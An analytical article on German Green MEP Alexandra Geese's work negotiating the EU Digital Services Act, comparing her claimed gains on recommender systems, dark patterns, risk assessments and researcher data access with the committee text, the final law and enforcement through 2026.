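# Alexandra Geese and the negotiation of the EU Digital Services Act

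## The Digital Services Act and Geese's part in negotiating it

Alexandra Geese is a German Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since 2019. Before that she worked as a conference interpreter, according to *Vitae*, the short biography on her website. She is the digital expert of the Greens/EFA, the Parliament's Green group, and negotiated the Digital Services Act (DSA) for the group between 2020 and 2022.

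The DSA, formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets out the duties of online services to their users and to public authorities in the European Union. It updates the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and keeps that law's central rule that a company storing other people's content is not liable for it unless the company learns that the content is illegal and fails to act. The DSA adds duties that depend on the size and kind of the service. A web host must let people report illegal content and must explain its removals. A social network or marketplace must also handle complaints and show who paid for an advertisement. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms (VLOPs), those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and to search engines of the same size. Each year these companies must carry out a systemic risk assessment, which analyses the harm their services may do to rights,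 public debate, health and safety. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

### What a shadow rapporteur can do

Only the Commission can formally propose a law of this kind. It published its proposal for the DSA on 15 December 2020. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then each prepared changes, and neither could pass the law without the other.

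In Parliament, the bill went to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). The Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose was the rapporteur, the member who leads on a bill for the whole Parliament. The other political groups each appointed a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with her, and Geese was the shadow for the Greens/EFA. A shadow rapporteur has one vote in committee and no veto. Her influence comes from drafting and from how much the other groups need her group's votes.

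Schaldemose (2021) set out her own version of the bill in *Draft report* on 28 May. Members replied with almost 3,000 amendments, according to Buri (2022) in *The European Parliament IMCO Committee's compromise text on the DSA*. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's records, lists 384 of these under Geese's name in *384 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/0361(COD)*. Some only adjust a phrase, but others would have changed the bill substantially. One of these was a new article forbidding companies to process personal data in order to choose who sees an advertisement.

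Because a committee cannot sensibly vote on thousands of competing texts, the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs merge them, article by article, into compromise amendments that several groups agree to support. When a compromise passes, the rival amendments to the same passage normally fall. The European Parliament's *Draft voting list* (2021), which the legal affairs committee drew up for its opinion on the DSA, includes on its first page a compromise on the opening articles under the names of the liberals, the Social Democrats and the Greens. A small group does most of its bargaining at this stage, when it can offer to support a whole article in return for a sentence or two of its own.

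The committee then votes on the text, followed by the full Parliament, which may change it again. The result becomes Parliament's opening position in the trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission over the final wording. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team in the trilogue, which includes the shadow rapporteurs.

### Her work in 2020, before there was a bill

Geese had worked on the subject for most of a year before the Commission's proposal appeared. Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, but it can adopt an own-initiative report asking the Commission to act. In 2020 it was preparing three such reports on the future DSA. Kolaja (2020), in *Parliament's voice in shaping the future Internet regulation*, names Geese as Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur on IMCO's report, which was led by the Maltese Social Democrat Alex Agius Saliba. The European Parliament's *Digital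 Services Act* (2020), dated 12 May, contains 112 amendments to that report. Geese tabled the first for her group with Marcel Kolaja, a Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens. She was also shadow rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on a separate report about fundamental rights, as Parltrack's *Activities of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2022(INI)* records, and she spoke when the plenary debated the reports together.

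In that debate, on 19 October 2020, Agius Saliba told the chamber that his committee had dealt with more than 1,000 amendments and thanked the shadow rapporteurs for their cooperation, according to the record of the European Parliament (2020). The European Parliament's *MEPs spell out their priorities for the Digital Services Act* describes the committee's demands, which included supervision backed by fines, duties for online marketplaces, and the principle that whatever is illegal offline is illegal online too. The resolutions Parliament passed that month went further on advertising and called for "a phase out, leading to a prohibition" of advertising based on tracking, as Buri notes.

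These documents show that Geese negotiated for her group at this stage, but not which sentences of the resolutions were hers. Parliament had taken a position close to hers on advertising before the Commission published the bill. That position was not binding, and the Commission's text required only transparency about advertisements. When members voted on binding wording a year later, there was no longer a majority for a ban.

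### Her diagnosis: the business model

Geese's case for the law starts with how large platforms earn their money. They sell advertising targeted by profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person. She calls this surveillance advertising. The longer platforms hold people's attention, the more advertisements they can show and the more data they can collect, so they tune their ranking software to hold it. Content that provokes fear or anger does this well. Geese argues that hate and disinformation therefore spread further than they would if nobody profited from them, and that the people they target stop taking part. "A lot of women are pushed out of the public debate," she said on a European Greens podcast during the trilogue.

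If that is right, deleting posts one at a time will not do much, because the software that spread them will keep spreading others. It also leaves private companies to judge what people may say. Geese wanted the law to cover how platforms design their services, what data they collect and how they rank content. When the plenary voted in January 2022, she stated the principle in *European Parliament votes on constitution for the internet* (2022), published by her group, Greens/EFA: "Platforms become liable for their own behaviour, not for the expressions of their users." Many of her amendments follow from this principle, including one that would have kept reported posts online until an authority had assessed them, unless they were manifestly illegal.

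Geese also made an economic argument in *The Parliamentary View* (2021), an interview with eco, the German internet industry's association. She said that rethinking the advertising business and adopting rules that let users of competing services communicate with each other would break up the concentration of value in a few companies and give smaller European ones an opportunity.

The Commission's proposal went some way towards all this, and she told the Green European Journal during the negotiations that it was good but "not a game changer". She objected that the companies would write their own risk assessments. She argued that Facebook and Google would never admit that their amplification systems threatened democracy. Nobody had experience of auditing such systems, so the likely auditors were spin-offs of the companies under audit. She wanted a public agency to oversee the development of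 independent auditors.

In early 2021, the evidence for the diagnosis that platforms' ranking favours divisive content was weak, because the data needed to confirm it belonged to the platforms. Geese was asking for access to that data partly on the basis of the same diagnosis.

### Frances Haugen's documents

Help came that autumn from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had leaked a large collection of internal documents, including the company's research into the harm its services did. On 8 November 2021, five weeks before the committee vote, she answered questions at a hearing in the European Parliament.

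Geese (2021) used the leak at several points in *Digital Services Act*, her account of the committee's text, which she published on the day of the vote. Leaked papers showed that Facebook exempted celebrities from rules that applied to everyone else, which supported a duty to apply terms and conditions evenly. On risk assessments, she wrote that the documents proved that Facebook "knows exactly what harm it does but chooses profit over people".

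That is a strong reading. Internal studies can show what a company's staff found and what its managers were told, but these come from one company, and the DSA's heaviest duties also cover online marketplaces and search engines. Her legal conclusion requires only a weaker claim, though. If a platform had studied its own harms and kept the results to itself, that was a reason to require platforms to assess and disclose such harms, whatever their size.

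Even after the hearing, the committee voted to let platforms invoke trade secrets when they explain their recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a user sees. Geese regretted this "especially in light of" Haugen's testimony.

### The vote in committee

IMCO voted on the amendments on the evening of 13 December 2021 and adopted the whole text the next morning, by 36 votes to 7 with 2 abstentions. The roll calls in the committee's minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 13 december 2021* (2021), show that the five Green votes could do little alone.

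With all 45 members voting, a majority was 23. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had 12 votes, the liberal Renew group 7 and the national conservative ECR group 4, which together made 23. The Social Democrats had 9 votes, the Greens 5 and the Left 2, so they too needed all of Renew to reach 23. The other six members, one unattached and the rest from the far-right ID group, often split their votes. Renew could therefore give either side a majority, and when it voted with the EPP, the Greens usually lost even if the Social Democrats supported them. Compromise amendment 16 failed in this way by 20 votes to 25, with the EPP, Renew and the ECR solidly against it.

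Geese blames a "centre-right majority" for her main defeats, but the roll calls only partly support this. In thirteen of them, all five Greens voted for a text that was defeated. The Social Democrats voted with the Greens on four of these texts and against them on nine. Some of those nine votes may have been part of the overall deal, since groups that sign a package often agree to vote down additions to it. The minutes list the texts by number, not subject, so they show who outvoted whom but not on what issue.

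In the final vote all five Greens backed the report, while the Left's two members opposed it. But Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate in Geese's group who had led the civil liberties committee's work on the bill, called the outcome "largely disappointing" for digital rights and promised new amendments, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose's draft report on DSA proposal* reports.

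### From the committee text to the law

The Council settled its position on 25 November 2021. The plenary reopened the text on 20 January 2022, and last-minute amendments made important changes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lawmakers reach agreement on Digital Services Act following last-minute legislative amendments*. Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 22 to 23 April, after sixteen hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 5 July by 539 votes to 54, with 30 abstentions, and the Council followed on 4 October. The DSA was signed into law on 19 October and entered into force on 16 November.

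Geese's analysis of 14 December 2021 therefore describes a draft that still had to go through a plenary vote and a trilogue. It is still a valuable source because it goes through the bill article by article and covers defeats as well as successes. But readers can easily mistake it for an account of the final law. A website about manipulative design lists it as Geese (2025), with a title that begins "An overview of the provisions successfully pushed through by the Greens/EFA" and ends "into the European Digital Services Act".

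As a guide to the final law, Geese's analysis of the committee's text overstates some gains and understates others. She counts a guarantee that services may offer end-to-end encryption and a ban on national real-name rules among the successes, but the corresponding article of the final law, Article 8, contains neither and forbids general monitoring obligations. The analysis is too pessimistic about advertising, since the plenary added restrictions five weeks later that the committee had not adopted. It is also hard to verify who deserves credit for some provisions. For some claims she gives the number of a Green amendment, which anyone can look up, but for others she writes only "we successfully". She lists the ban on dark patterns, meaning interface designs that deceive or push users into choices they did not intend, as a Green success, while Agence Europe describes it as one of Renew's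 priorities.

The article numbers changed as well.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Committee text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | none | 13a | 25 |
| Advertising on platforms | 24 | 24 | 26 and 28 |
| Recommender systems | 29 | 24a and 29 | 27 and 38 |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 26 and 27 | 26 and 27 | 34 and 35 |
| Researchers' access to data | 31 | 31 | 40 |

The overlapping article numbers are easy to confuse. Article 26 is the duty to assess risks in her analysis but covers advertising in the law.

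## Recommender systems and dark patterns

Geese counts new rules on recommender systems and a ban on dark patterns among the Greens' successes. In both cases the committee went well beyond the Commission's proposal, and the final law kept only part of what the committee had added. Her claim to credit is weaker on recommender systems, because the rapporteur had already proposed most of what the Greens wanted.

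### Explaining how a feed is ordered

A video platform's recommender system might score each clip by how likely someone is to watch it to the end, based on what that person and similar people have watched before. The factors in the score are called parameters, and their weights determine how the videos are ranked, but the user sees only the resulting list.

The Commission's Article 29 would have required only VLOPs to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them, "including at least one option which is not based on profiling". So the feed without profiling was already in the Commission's proposal, although Geese lists it among the things "we got". But the proposal was loosely drafted and referred to options that platforms "may have made available", which left some doubt about whether a platform had to create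 one.

The Greens' main demand was amendment 1518, which Parltrack (2021) lists under Geese's name. It covered online platforms in general and dropped the word "main". Platforms would have had to disclose their ranking criteria, the weight of each criterion, their input data and their performance measures. They would also have had to explain how a user's behaviour affected the results and what goal the system was optimised for. This last requirement matters most for Geese's diagnosis, because a platform that tuned its feed to maximise viewing time would have had to disclose that.

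Most of the Greens' proposals were already in the draft report that Schaldemose had submitted to the European Parliament six weeks earlier. Its new Article 24a applied to all platforms and required them to disclose their recommender systems' criteria, weights and goals, and the role of user behaviour. Both texts contain the phrase "how these criteria are weighted against each other", and both made a feed without profiling the default. Schaldemose went further than the Greens on some points. Her draft would have required platforms to get consent before using profiling to recommend anything, and would have let users view and delete the profiles behind their feeds.

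| | Commission's proposal | Schaldemose's draft | Green amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain its ranking | VLOPs | All platforms | All platforms except micro-enterprises and small non-profits | All platforms except micro and small enterprises |
| What the explanation must cover | Main parameters | Criteria, weights, goals, role of user behaviour | The same, plus input data and performance metrics | Most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance |
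| Who must offer a feed without profiling | VLOPs | All platforms, as the default | All platforms, as the default | VLOPs and very large search engines, with no rule on the default |

Geese writes that "we successfully suggested a change in scope" to cover all platforms. The Greens asked for this change and the committee adopted it, but the rapporteur, whose support mattered most, had asked for it first. It is more accurate to say that the Greens supported the change.

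The committee put the duty to explain rankings in Article 24a. It kept the option of recommendations without profiling in Article 29, for very large online platforms (VLOPs) only, and did not require them to make it the default. Buri reads the text as clearly requiring VLOPs to offer this option, which settled the doubt about the Commission's wording.

Geese objected to the exception for trade secrets, which she blamed on the centre-right. She also objected that platforms had to explain only the "main" parameters, those "most significant" to the result. She wrote that these conditions together "essentially void the Article of meaning".

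The final law dropped the trade-secret clause but kept the other two qualifiers. Neither Article 27, which sets out the duty for all platforms, nor Article 38, which requires the largest services to offer an option without profiling, contains an exception for trade secrets. A platform must state its main parameters, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but it need not publish the weights or say what the system is optimised for. A video service could probably comply by writing that viewing history counts most because it best predicts what people enjoy.

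Geese's warning that the qualifiers would empty the article was largely right for outside experts, who need more than a paragraph in the terms and conditions to test whether a feed favours divisive content. But a complete list of parameters would not help ordinary users much either, since a large system may use thousands of signals and change them often. The word "main" is therefore defensible in a rule written for users. The trade-secret clause was harder to defend, because a company could have invoked it to avoid giving even a short explanation. Parliament and the Council dropped that clause.

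The final law exempts micro and small enterprises from Article 27, so the claim that the rules apply "irrespective of platform size" also needs correcting. The table of contents by the media law institute EMR (2022) places the article in a section that opens with this exclusion. In EU law, micro and small enterprises are firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The committee text had the same exclusion and also let medium-sized firms apply for a waiver.

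### Letting someone else order the feed

The Greens' most ambitious idea on recommender systems was interoperability. Amendment 1703 would have required very large online platforms to let users choose a recommender system from another provider, where one was available. The amendment appears in Parltrack's *229 Amendments of Rasmus ANDRESEN related to 2020/0361(COD)* (2021) because Andresen, another German Green, also signed it.

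The platform would have kept the accounts, the content and the app. A user who disliked its ranking could have picked another recommender system, run perhaps by a newspaper, a university or a start-up. The platform would then have had to give that provider access to the same software features that its own recommender system used, through application programming interfaces, which let one program request data or actions from another. The outside system would have ranked the available posts, and the user would have seen them in that order without leaving the platform or losing any contacts.

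Two further amendments dealt with ways a platform might undermine this. Amendment 1705 would have let a platform restrict an outsider's access only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances and on security grounds. The platform would have had to notify the outsider and a new EU agency within 24 hours, and the agency could have lifted the restriction. Amendment 1706 would have barred the platform from making commercial use of data it obtained through the arrangement.

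The proposal follows from Geese's view of the business model, since telling users how a platform ranks content does not change the platform's incentive. A competing provider that earned its money differently could rank content with a different goal. The proposal would also have weakened the hold a large network has over users who accept its feed because their friends are there.

This approach has serious difficulties, though. To order a feed well, the outside provider needs to know something about the user and about the posts, many of which come from friends who never agreed to deal with that provider. The amendment required compliance with data protection law, but this does not settle how much a provider could lawfully learn. It is also unclear who would pay for the alternatives. A provider funded by advertising would have much the same reason to maximise attention as the platform it replaced.

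According to Geese, Renew and the EPP rejected the idea. It did not enter the committee text or the final law. The final law lets users choose only among the options the platform provides.

### The feed without profiling in practice

Amazon contested even that more modest right. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), it challenged the Commission's decision to designate its store as a VLOP and asked, failing that, to be freed from the duty to offer an option without profiling for each recommender system. The General Court dismissed the action in November 2025. For a shop, the duty covers product suggestions, which are very different from the hate and disinformation that Geese had in mind.

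A Dutch case shows why the default matters. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but switched users back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, and on 2 October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to make the option easy to reach and to remember the user's choice. The court also treated the repeated resetting as a breach of the rule on manipulative design. Meta said it would appeal. If the default that Schaldemose and the Greens wanted had become law, users would not have had to find a setting to avoid the profiled feed.

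In February 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against the online retailer Shein, partly over whether it explains its recommendations properly and offers an alternative without profiling. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach. The DSA also requires very large online platforms to examine their recommender systems in their risk assessments.

### From amendment 1014 to a ban on dark patterns

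The Commission's proposal had no article on dark patterns. Parliament added one, and in its briefing *Strengthening EU proposals on deceptive platform design*, the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung urged lawmakers to keep it.

Geese says that this article, 13a in the committee text, was based on Green amendment 1014. The amendment had three parts:

- It prohibited dark patterns on the interfaces of all intermediary services, a category that includes internet access providers and web hosts as well as platforms.
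- A choice that a user made through a prohibited design would not have counted as consent.
- The new EU agency the Greens wanted would have had to publish guidelines with a list of forbidden designs and keep it up to date.

The committee kept the general prohibition but wrote a list into the article itself. By Geese's account, services could not:

- give one consent option more visual prominence than another;
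- repeatedly ask a user for consent;
- urge a user to change a setting;
- make it difficult to cancel a service;
- ask for consent when the user had already objected by automated means, such as a "Do Not Track" signal from the browser.

The Commission could update the list to cover new tricks without waiting for a new law, a power that Geese says her group "successfully insisted" on.

At the last minute, the EPP added a sentence to the corresponding recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to this sentence, the article should not stop providers from offering users new services, and "it should be possible to approach a user again in a reasonable time", even after a refusal. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and Geese feared that this one would weaken the ban. Her concern was reasonable, because companies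 could use the sentence to argue that a second or third request was not "repeated" if they left enough time between requests.

Schaldemose's draft mentioned dark patterns only in connection with recommender systems, which she wanted platforms to design so that they did not mislead or manipulate users. The Greens' amendment 1014 went much further by prohibiting dark patterns in every kind of interface. Geese therefore has a better claim to credit for the general ban in Article 13a than for the rules on recommender systems. But the amendment does not contain the article's five banned practices, so it does not prove that the Greens wrote them, and Renew had also made a ban on dark patterns a priority. The Greens can fairly be credited with supplying a general ban that had support beyond their group.

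### What Article 25 left out

Inside Privacy's *European Parliament agrees draft Digital Services Act* reports that Parliament's plenary kept a prohibition on dark patterns in its negotiating position. Negotiators then changed it considerably in the trilogue. Article 25 of the final law, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

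That rule is broad, but it applies to fewer companies than the committee's version, which covered all intermediary services. Article 25 covers only online platforms and exempts micro and small ones. It also drops the committee's list of banned practices. Instead, the Commission "may issue guidelines" on how the rule applies to specific practices, and the article names three: giving some choices more prominence, asking again after the user has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. This structure, with a general ban in the law and the detail in guidelines, is closer to amendment 1014 than the committee text was, but the Greens wanted to oblige an agency to write the guidelines.

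Recital 67 of the final law keeps the statement from the EPP's recital that the rules should not prevent providers from offering users new or additional services, but omits the passage about approaching users again after a refusal.

The largest change is in the second paragraph, which exempts practices covered by Directive 2005/29/EC, which bans unfair commercial practices towards consumers, or by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Three of the committee's five practices concerned requests for consent. On a platform, most such requests are for consent to process personal data, so these practices now fall largely under the GDPR. A trader's obstruction of a consumer trying to cancel a paid subscription will often fall under the directive.

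Those practices are still subject to the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given, and to the directive, which prohibits misleading and aggressive conduct. Lawmakers had a reason to avoid overlap, since two authorities could otherwise judge the same cookie banner by different rules and reach different results. But Geese wanted the DSA to cover designs that existing law had failed to stop, and the exclusion leaves many of them to the data protection and consumer authorities that were already dealing with them. In April 2022, after the negotiators reached their deal, she said that the text had been weakened.

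### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. This was its first decision finding a breach of the act. It had opened proceedings in December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). One breach concerned Article 25, and the others concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data.

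The design at issue was the blue checkmark that X displays beside "verified" accounts. The Commission objected that "anyone can pay to obtain the 'verified' status" (quoted in PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*) without X meaningfully checking who is behind the account, so users find it hard to judge whether an account is authentic. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) adds that the Commission saw a greater risk of scams, including impersonation. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that the Commission found X had violated its duty not to use deceptive design.

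X gave users a false signal about other people's accounts. It did not press anyone for consent or hide a cancel button, and what it did resembles none of the committee's five practices. The Commission could still act because Article 25 prohibits deception in general terms. This supports the Greens' original choice of a broad ban and shows that the article still covers some practices despite the exclusion for consumer and data protection law. The case is less informative about how the article applies to the nagging and lopsided consent banners that Geese complained about in 2021.

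The Commission has also applied the rule to forms for reporting illegal content. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in these forms that could confuse people and discourage them from finishing a report. Companies can reply to preliminary findings before the Commission decides.

### One user under the two texts

Suppose a woman in Lisbon opens a video app with 60 million monthly users in the EU. The company uses a banner to ask whether it may track her activity to personalise what she sees, and she refuses.

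The committee text required platforms to display "refuse" as prominently as "accept" when asking for consent, and barred them from asking repeatedly. They could not ask at all if a user's browser had already sent an automated objection. Users could look up the main parameters behind their recommendations, unless the company claimed trade secrecy, and could switch to a feed without profiling. Platforms could not then urge them to switch back. They also could not make it difficult to cancel a paid subscription.

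The final law is better for users on one point, because it has no trade-secret clause for a company to rely on when explaining its recommendations. Users can still choose a feed without profiling, and the control must be directly accessible from where the ranking appears in the app. Complaints about a consent banner that favours one option or keeps returning will normally go to a data protection authority. If the company obstructs cancellation, consumer law will probably apply. Article 25 may still help if the app pesters users to return to the profiled feed, provided that the GDPR does not already cover the request.

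A user's rights also depend on the size of the company. On a medium-sized platform with five million users, Articles 25 and 27 would protect her, but she would have no right to a feed without profiling. On a platform run by a small firm, she would have none of these rights. The Greens' amendments would have given her a feed without profiling by default on both platforms, unless the small firm had fewer than ten staff and so counted as a micro-enterprise. On a large video app, the amendments would also have let her ask another company to choose the next video.

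## Risk assessments and researchers' access to data

Users can choose a feed without profiling, but that option does not show how the default feed affects public debate across a country, which was Geese's larger concern. To address this, VLOPs and very large search engines must assess their risks every year and give data to regulators and certain outside researchers, who can check whether the assessment is accurate.

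Giving researchers access to data helps make up for a weakness in the risk assessments. A company that assesses itself decides which tests to run and how to describe the results, and Geese had objected to self-assessment during the negotiations. In October 2025, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ran into this problem with AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Google said it had assessed their risks, but AlgorithmWatch called the details "mysterious" and requested data.

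### What the assessment must cover

Article 26 of the Commission's proposal already required a yearly risk assessment. The committee rewrote most of the article, and its report prints the two versions side by side (European Parliament, 2021). Article 34 of the final law kept much of the committee's version.

| Change Geese claims | Commission's proposal | Committee text | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
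| Algorithmic systems | Recommender, moderation and advertising systems | Algorithmic systems in general | Any relevant algorithmic system |
| Assessment before a launch | None | Before new services | Before features likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| Harm from intended design | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| Amplification | "Rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal or rule-breaking content | Amplification of these and other harmful content | Amplification of illegal or rule-breaking content |
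| Data collection and profiling | Not mentioned | Both named | "Data related practices" |
| Supporting documents | No duty to send them | Sent to regulators | Kept for three years and sent on request |

The change most relevant to Geese's argument about the business model concerned risks from a service's intended design. The Commission's clause on civic discourse and elections covered only "intentional manipulation" of a service, for instance by a network of fake accounts. It did not cover a ranking system that worked as designed and rewarded the angriest posts. Other parts of the article might have covered such a system, since they referred to the "functioning" of the service and to freedom of expression. The committee added "risks inherent to the intended operation of the service". On this point, Article 34 gave Geese what she wanted in simpler wording than the committee's. It omits the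 added phrase but covers any actual or foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse or elections, whatever the cause.

The rule on launches changed more. The committee wanted platforms to assess risks before launching a new service, but new services have few users, and the duties begin only after the Commission has designated a service as very large. The final wording covers new features in services already designated, which is how large platforms introduce most of their products. Its weak point is that the company makes the first judgement about whether a feature will have a "critical impact", the threshold for requiring an assessment.

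Her gains on amplification and data survived in a weaker form. The sentence on amplification now mentions only content that is illegal or breaks the platform's own rules, but much of the divisive material that worries Geese is legal and within those rules. Platforms still cannot ignore lawful posts, because they must examine how the design of their recommender systems affects civic discourse. The phrase "data related practices" is vague but broad enough to include profiling.

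The change on documents was a loss. Regulators receive a report of the results, and the public receives a version from which the company may remove confidential passages. But regulators have to ask for the supporting documents, which could include internal research like the studies Haugen leaked, and they may never ask if they do not suspect a problem.

Geese gives no amendment numbers for these changes, so her list is better evidence of what the committee adopted than of what the Greens wrote. She records that Green amendments on environmental risks failed, and Article 34 does not list such risks. Opponents could reasonably have replied that a data centre's energy use belongs in energy law. But the list in Article 34 matters because platforms will put their effort into the harms they have to report on. Griffin's *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats the whole system of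 risk management as an arena for political power.

### Reducing the risks and auditing the result

Article 35 requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have identified. It gives examples, such as changing a recommender system, but lets companies choose which measures to take. The committee had included changes to a platform's "advertising model" among the examples, but the final law refers to "advertising systems", which a company could adjust without reconsidering how it makes money. The committee also wanted the Commission to evaluate every large platform's measures, but the final article contains no such duty.

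Geese had worried that the auditors would be too close to the companies, and she claims stricter independence rules as a gain. The committee wanted to admit only auditors vetted by the Commission and to make audit staff wait 12 months after leaving the audit firm before working for a platform they had audited. The final law contains neither rule. It bars an audit firm from selling the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years. These limits apply to the firm, so they do not stop an individual auditor from taking a job at the platform.

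### Enforcement in 2026

In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok, a chatbot built into the network that could produce sexualised images of real people. One issue was whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its service. The case therefore tests the final rule on launches. Under the committee's wording, X could have argued that Grok was a new feature rather than a new service.

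The following month the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender system. In its view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. The committee text had listed "behavioural addictions" as a risk. The final article mentions only serious harm to well-being and leaves addiction to a recital, but the Commission evidently considers this enough to cover addictive design.

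The TikTok case is closer to Geese's diagnosis than the X decision of December 2025 because it concerns features that hold people's attention. But the findings are preliminary, and they concern compulsive use rather than whether ranking for attention spreads hate and disinformation, which outsiders cannot determine without data.

### What Geese wanted on data access

In her December 2021 analysis, Geese cited two recent cases in which Facebook acted against researchers who collected data without a legal right to it. Facebook had suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements, and had threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action for monitoring Instagram's feed.

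Article 31 of the Commission's proposal gave vetted researchers access to platform data for studying systemic risks. A regulator had to approve them, and they had to belong to academic institutions and have a record of expertise. The committee extended this access to non-profit organisations, as Geese wanted. It also gave both groups a right to aggregate figures on how many people had seen a piece of content before the platform removed it.

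The final law contains neither provision in that form. A vetted researcher must belong to a "research organisation", a term from EU copyright law for bodies whose main purpose is scientific research or teaching that includes research. According to a recital, this may include civil society organisations that do scientific research to support their public interest mission. A non-profit with a serious research programme can therefore qualify, but one that mainly campaigns probably cannot. Researchers can still request the viewing figures case by case.

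Geese also wanted fixed deadlines for handing over data, but she did not get them in committee or in the final law, which requires access "within a reasonable period". She was also unable to secure a right to request data through three national regulators in countries where a service has users. Researchers may apply to the regulator in their own country, called a Digital Services Coordinator, but it can only make an initial assessment, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision.

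Some changes in the trilogue helped researchers. Negotiators dropped the requirement that applicants have a proven record of expertise, which would have excluded many younger researchers. The committee's text would have let a platform cut off access as soon as a regulator reported a suspected breach of the conditions. Under the final law, the coordinator must first investigate and hear the researcher. The final law also gives regulators a stronger power than the committee's text did, letting them require platforms to explain how their algorithmic systems work and how they test them.

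### The trade-secret ground

The Commission's text let a platform ask for changes to a data request if access would endanger "the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets". The committee deleted "in particular trade secrets" and kept the rest. In December 2021 Geese called it a "big Green success" that the committee had removed a loophole allowing companies to block access by invoking trade secrets. But a platform could have raised the same objection under the shorter text, because a trade secret is confidential by definition.

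The plenary kept the deletion in its position of January 2022 (European Parliament, 2022), but Article 40(5) of the final law restores the words, so a researcher can no longer argue that lawmakers deleted them for a reason. Geese's modest success in the committee text therefore did not carry over into the law. The dispute over trade secrets in explanations of recommender systems had the opposite outcome.

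Under Article 40(5), however, a platform cannot simply refuse a request. It has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request, and must propose another way of providing the data or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) cites Recital 97, under which commercial interests "should not lead to a refusal" of data necessary for the research. The more likely danger is that a platform offers something less useful than the researcher asked for, and that the coordinator, who knows the company's systems less well, accepts it.

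### Two routes to the data

Article 40(12) of the final law also requires the largest services to give researchers access to data that is already public on their interfaces, without vetting by a coordinator. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the committee text included this requirement.

| | Vetted route: Article 40(4) and (8) | Public-data route: Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Can include internal data | Data publicly accessible on the service, in real time where possible |
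| Who handles the request | The coordinator | The platform |
| Position of non-profits | Must qualify as research organisations | Expressly included |
| Permitted research | Systemic risks and the measures against them | Systemic risks |

Researchers on both routes must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Non-profits lost the general eligibility for internal data that the committee had given them, but gained an explicit right to public data, which is more useful for some research questions than for others.

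Suppose a non-profit in Warsaw suspects that a social network demotes posts about abortion, leaving them online but showing them to fewer people. The non-profit uses the public-data route to collect several thousand of these posts and compares them with other posts by the same accounts. The abortion posts average 600 views and the others 1,000.

Demotion could explain the gap, but so could users' behaviour. They may scroll past the subject, or share it less because they fear an argument, and the ranking software may respond to that. To tell these explanations apart, the non-profit needs to know whether the platform applied a demotion rule to the posts, and how often they appeared in feeds before and after. The platform holds that information internally.

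The non-profit must therefore use the vetted route. If it is not a research organisation, it will need a university partner whose researchers can apply. The researchers would identify a systemic risk, such as harm to freedom of expression, and explain why they need the demotion records for a particular period. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform might object that its demotion rules are a trade secret and offer daily totals of how often it showed demoted posts and other posts. Those totals might establish that demotion happened, but not why the platform chose those posts.

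Under the committee text, the non-profit could have applied in its own name. But the guaranteed viewing figures would not have helped it, because they covered only content the platform had removed.

### How access has worked since 2025

The vetted route could not operate until the Commission had adopted a delegated act, a supplementary regulation containing the technical rules. The committee's text would have required this within a year of the DSA's entry into force, by November 2023, but the final law set no deadline. The Commission adopted the act in July 2025. The act created a central portal for applications and specified what they must contain, including a description of the data and an explanation of why access is necessary and proportionate. Researchers could first apply at the end of October 2025.

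Botero Arcila and colleagues see a problem with that test of necessity because researchers have to say which data they need before they know what a platform holds or how its systems behave. A keyword-based request returns only what the researcher already thought to look for. They argue for a broad reading of Article 40 that would include system-level data, information on how the whole platform operates over a period. Broader access raises privacy concerns, since many users have never agreed to take part in research. It is not always more intrusive, though, because system-level data includes aggregate figures, which can reveal less about individuals than a sample of their posts does.

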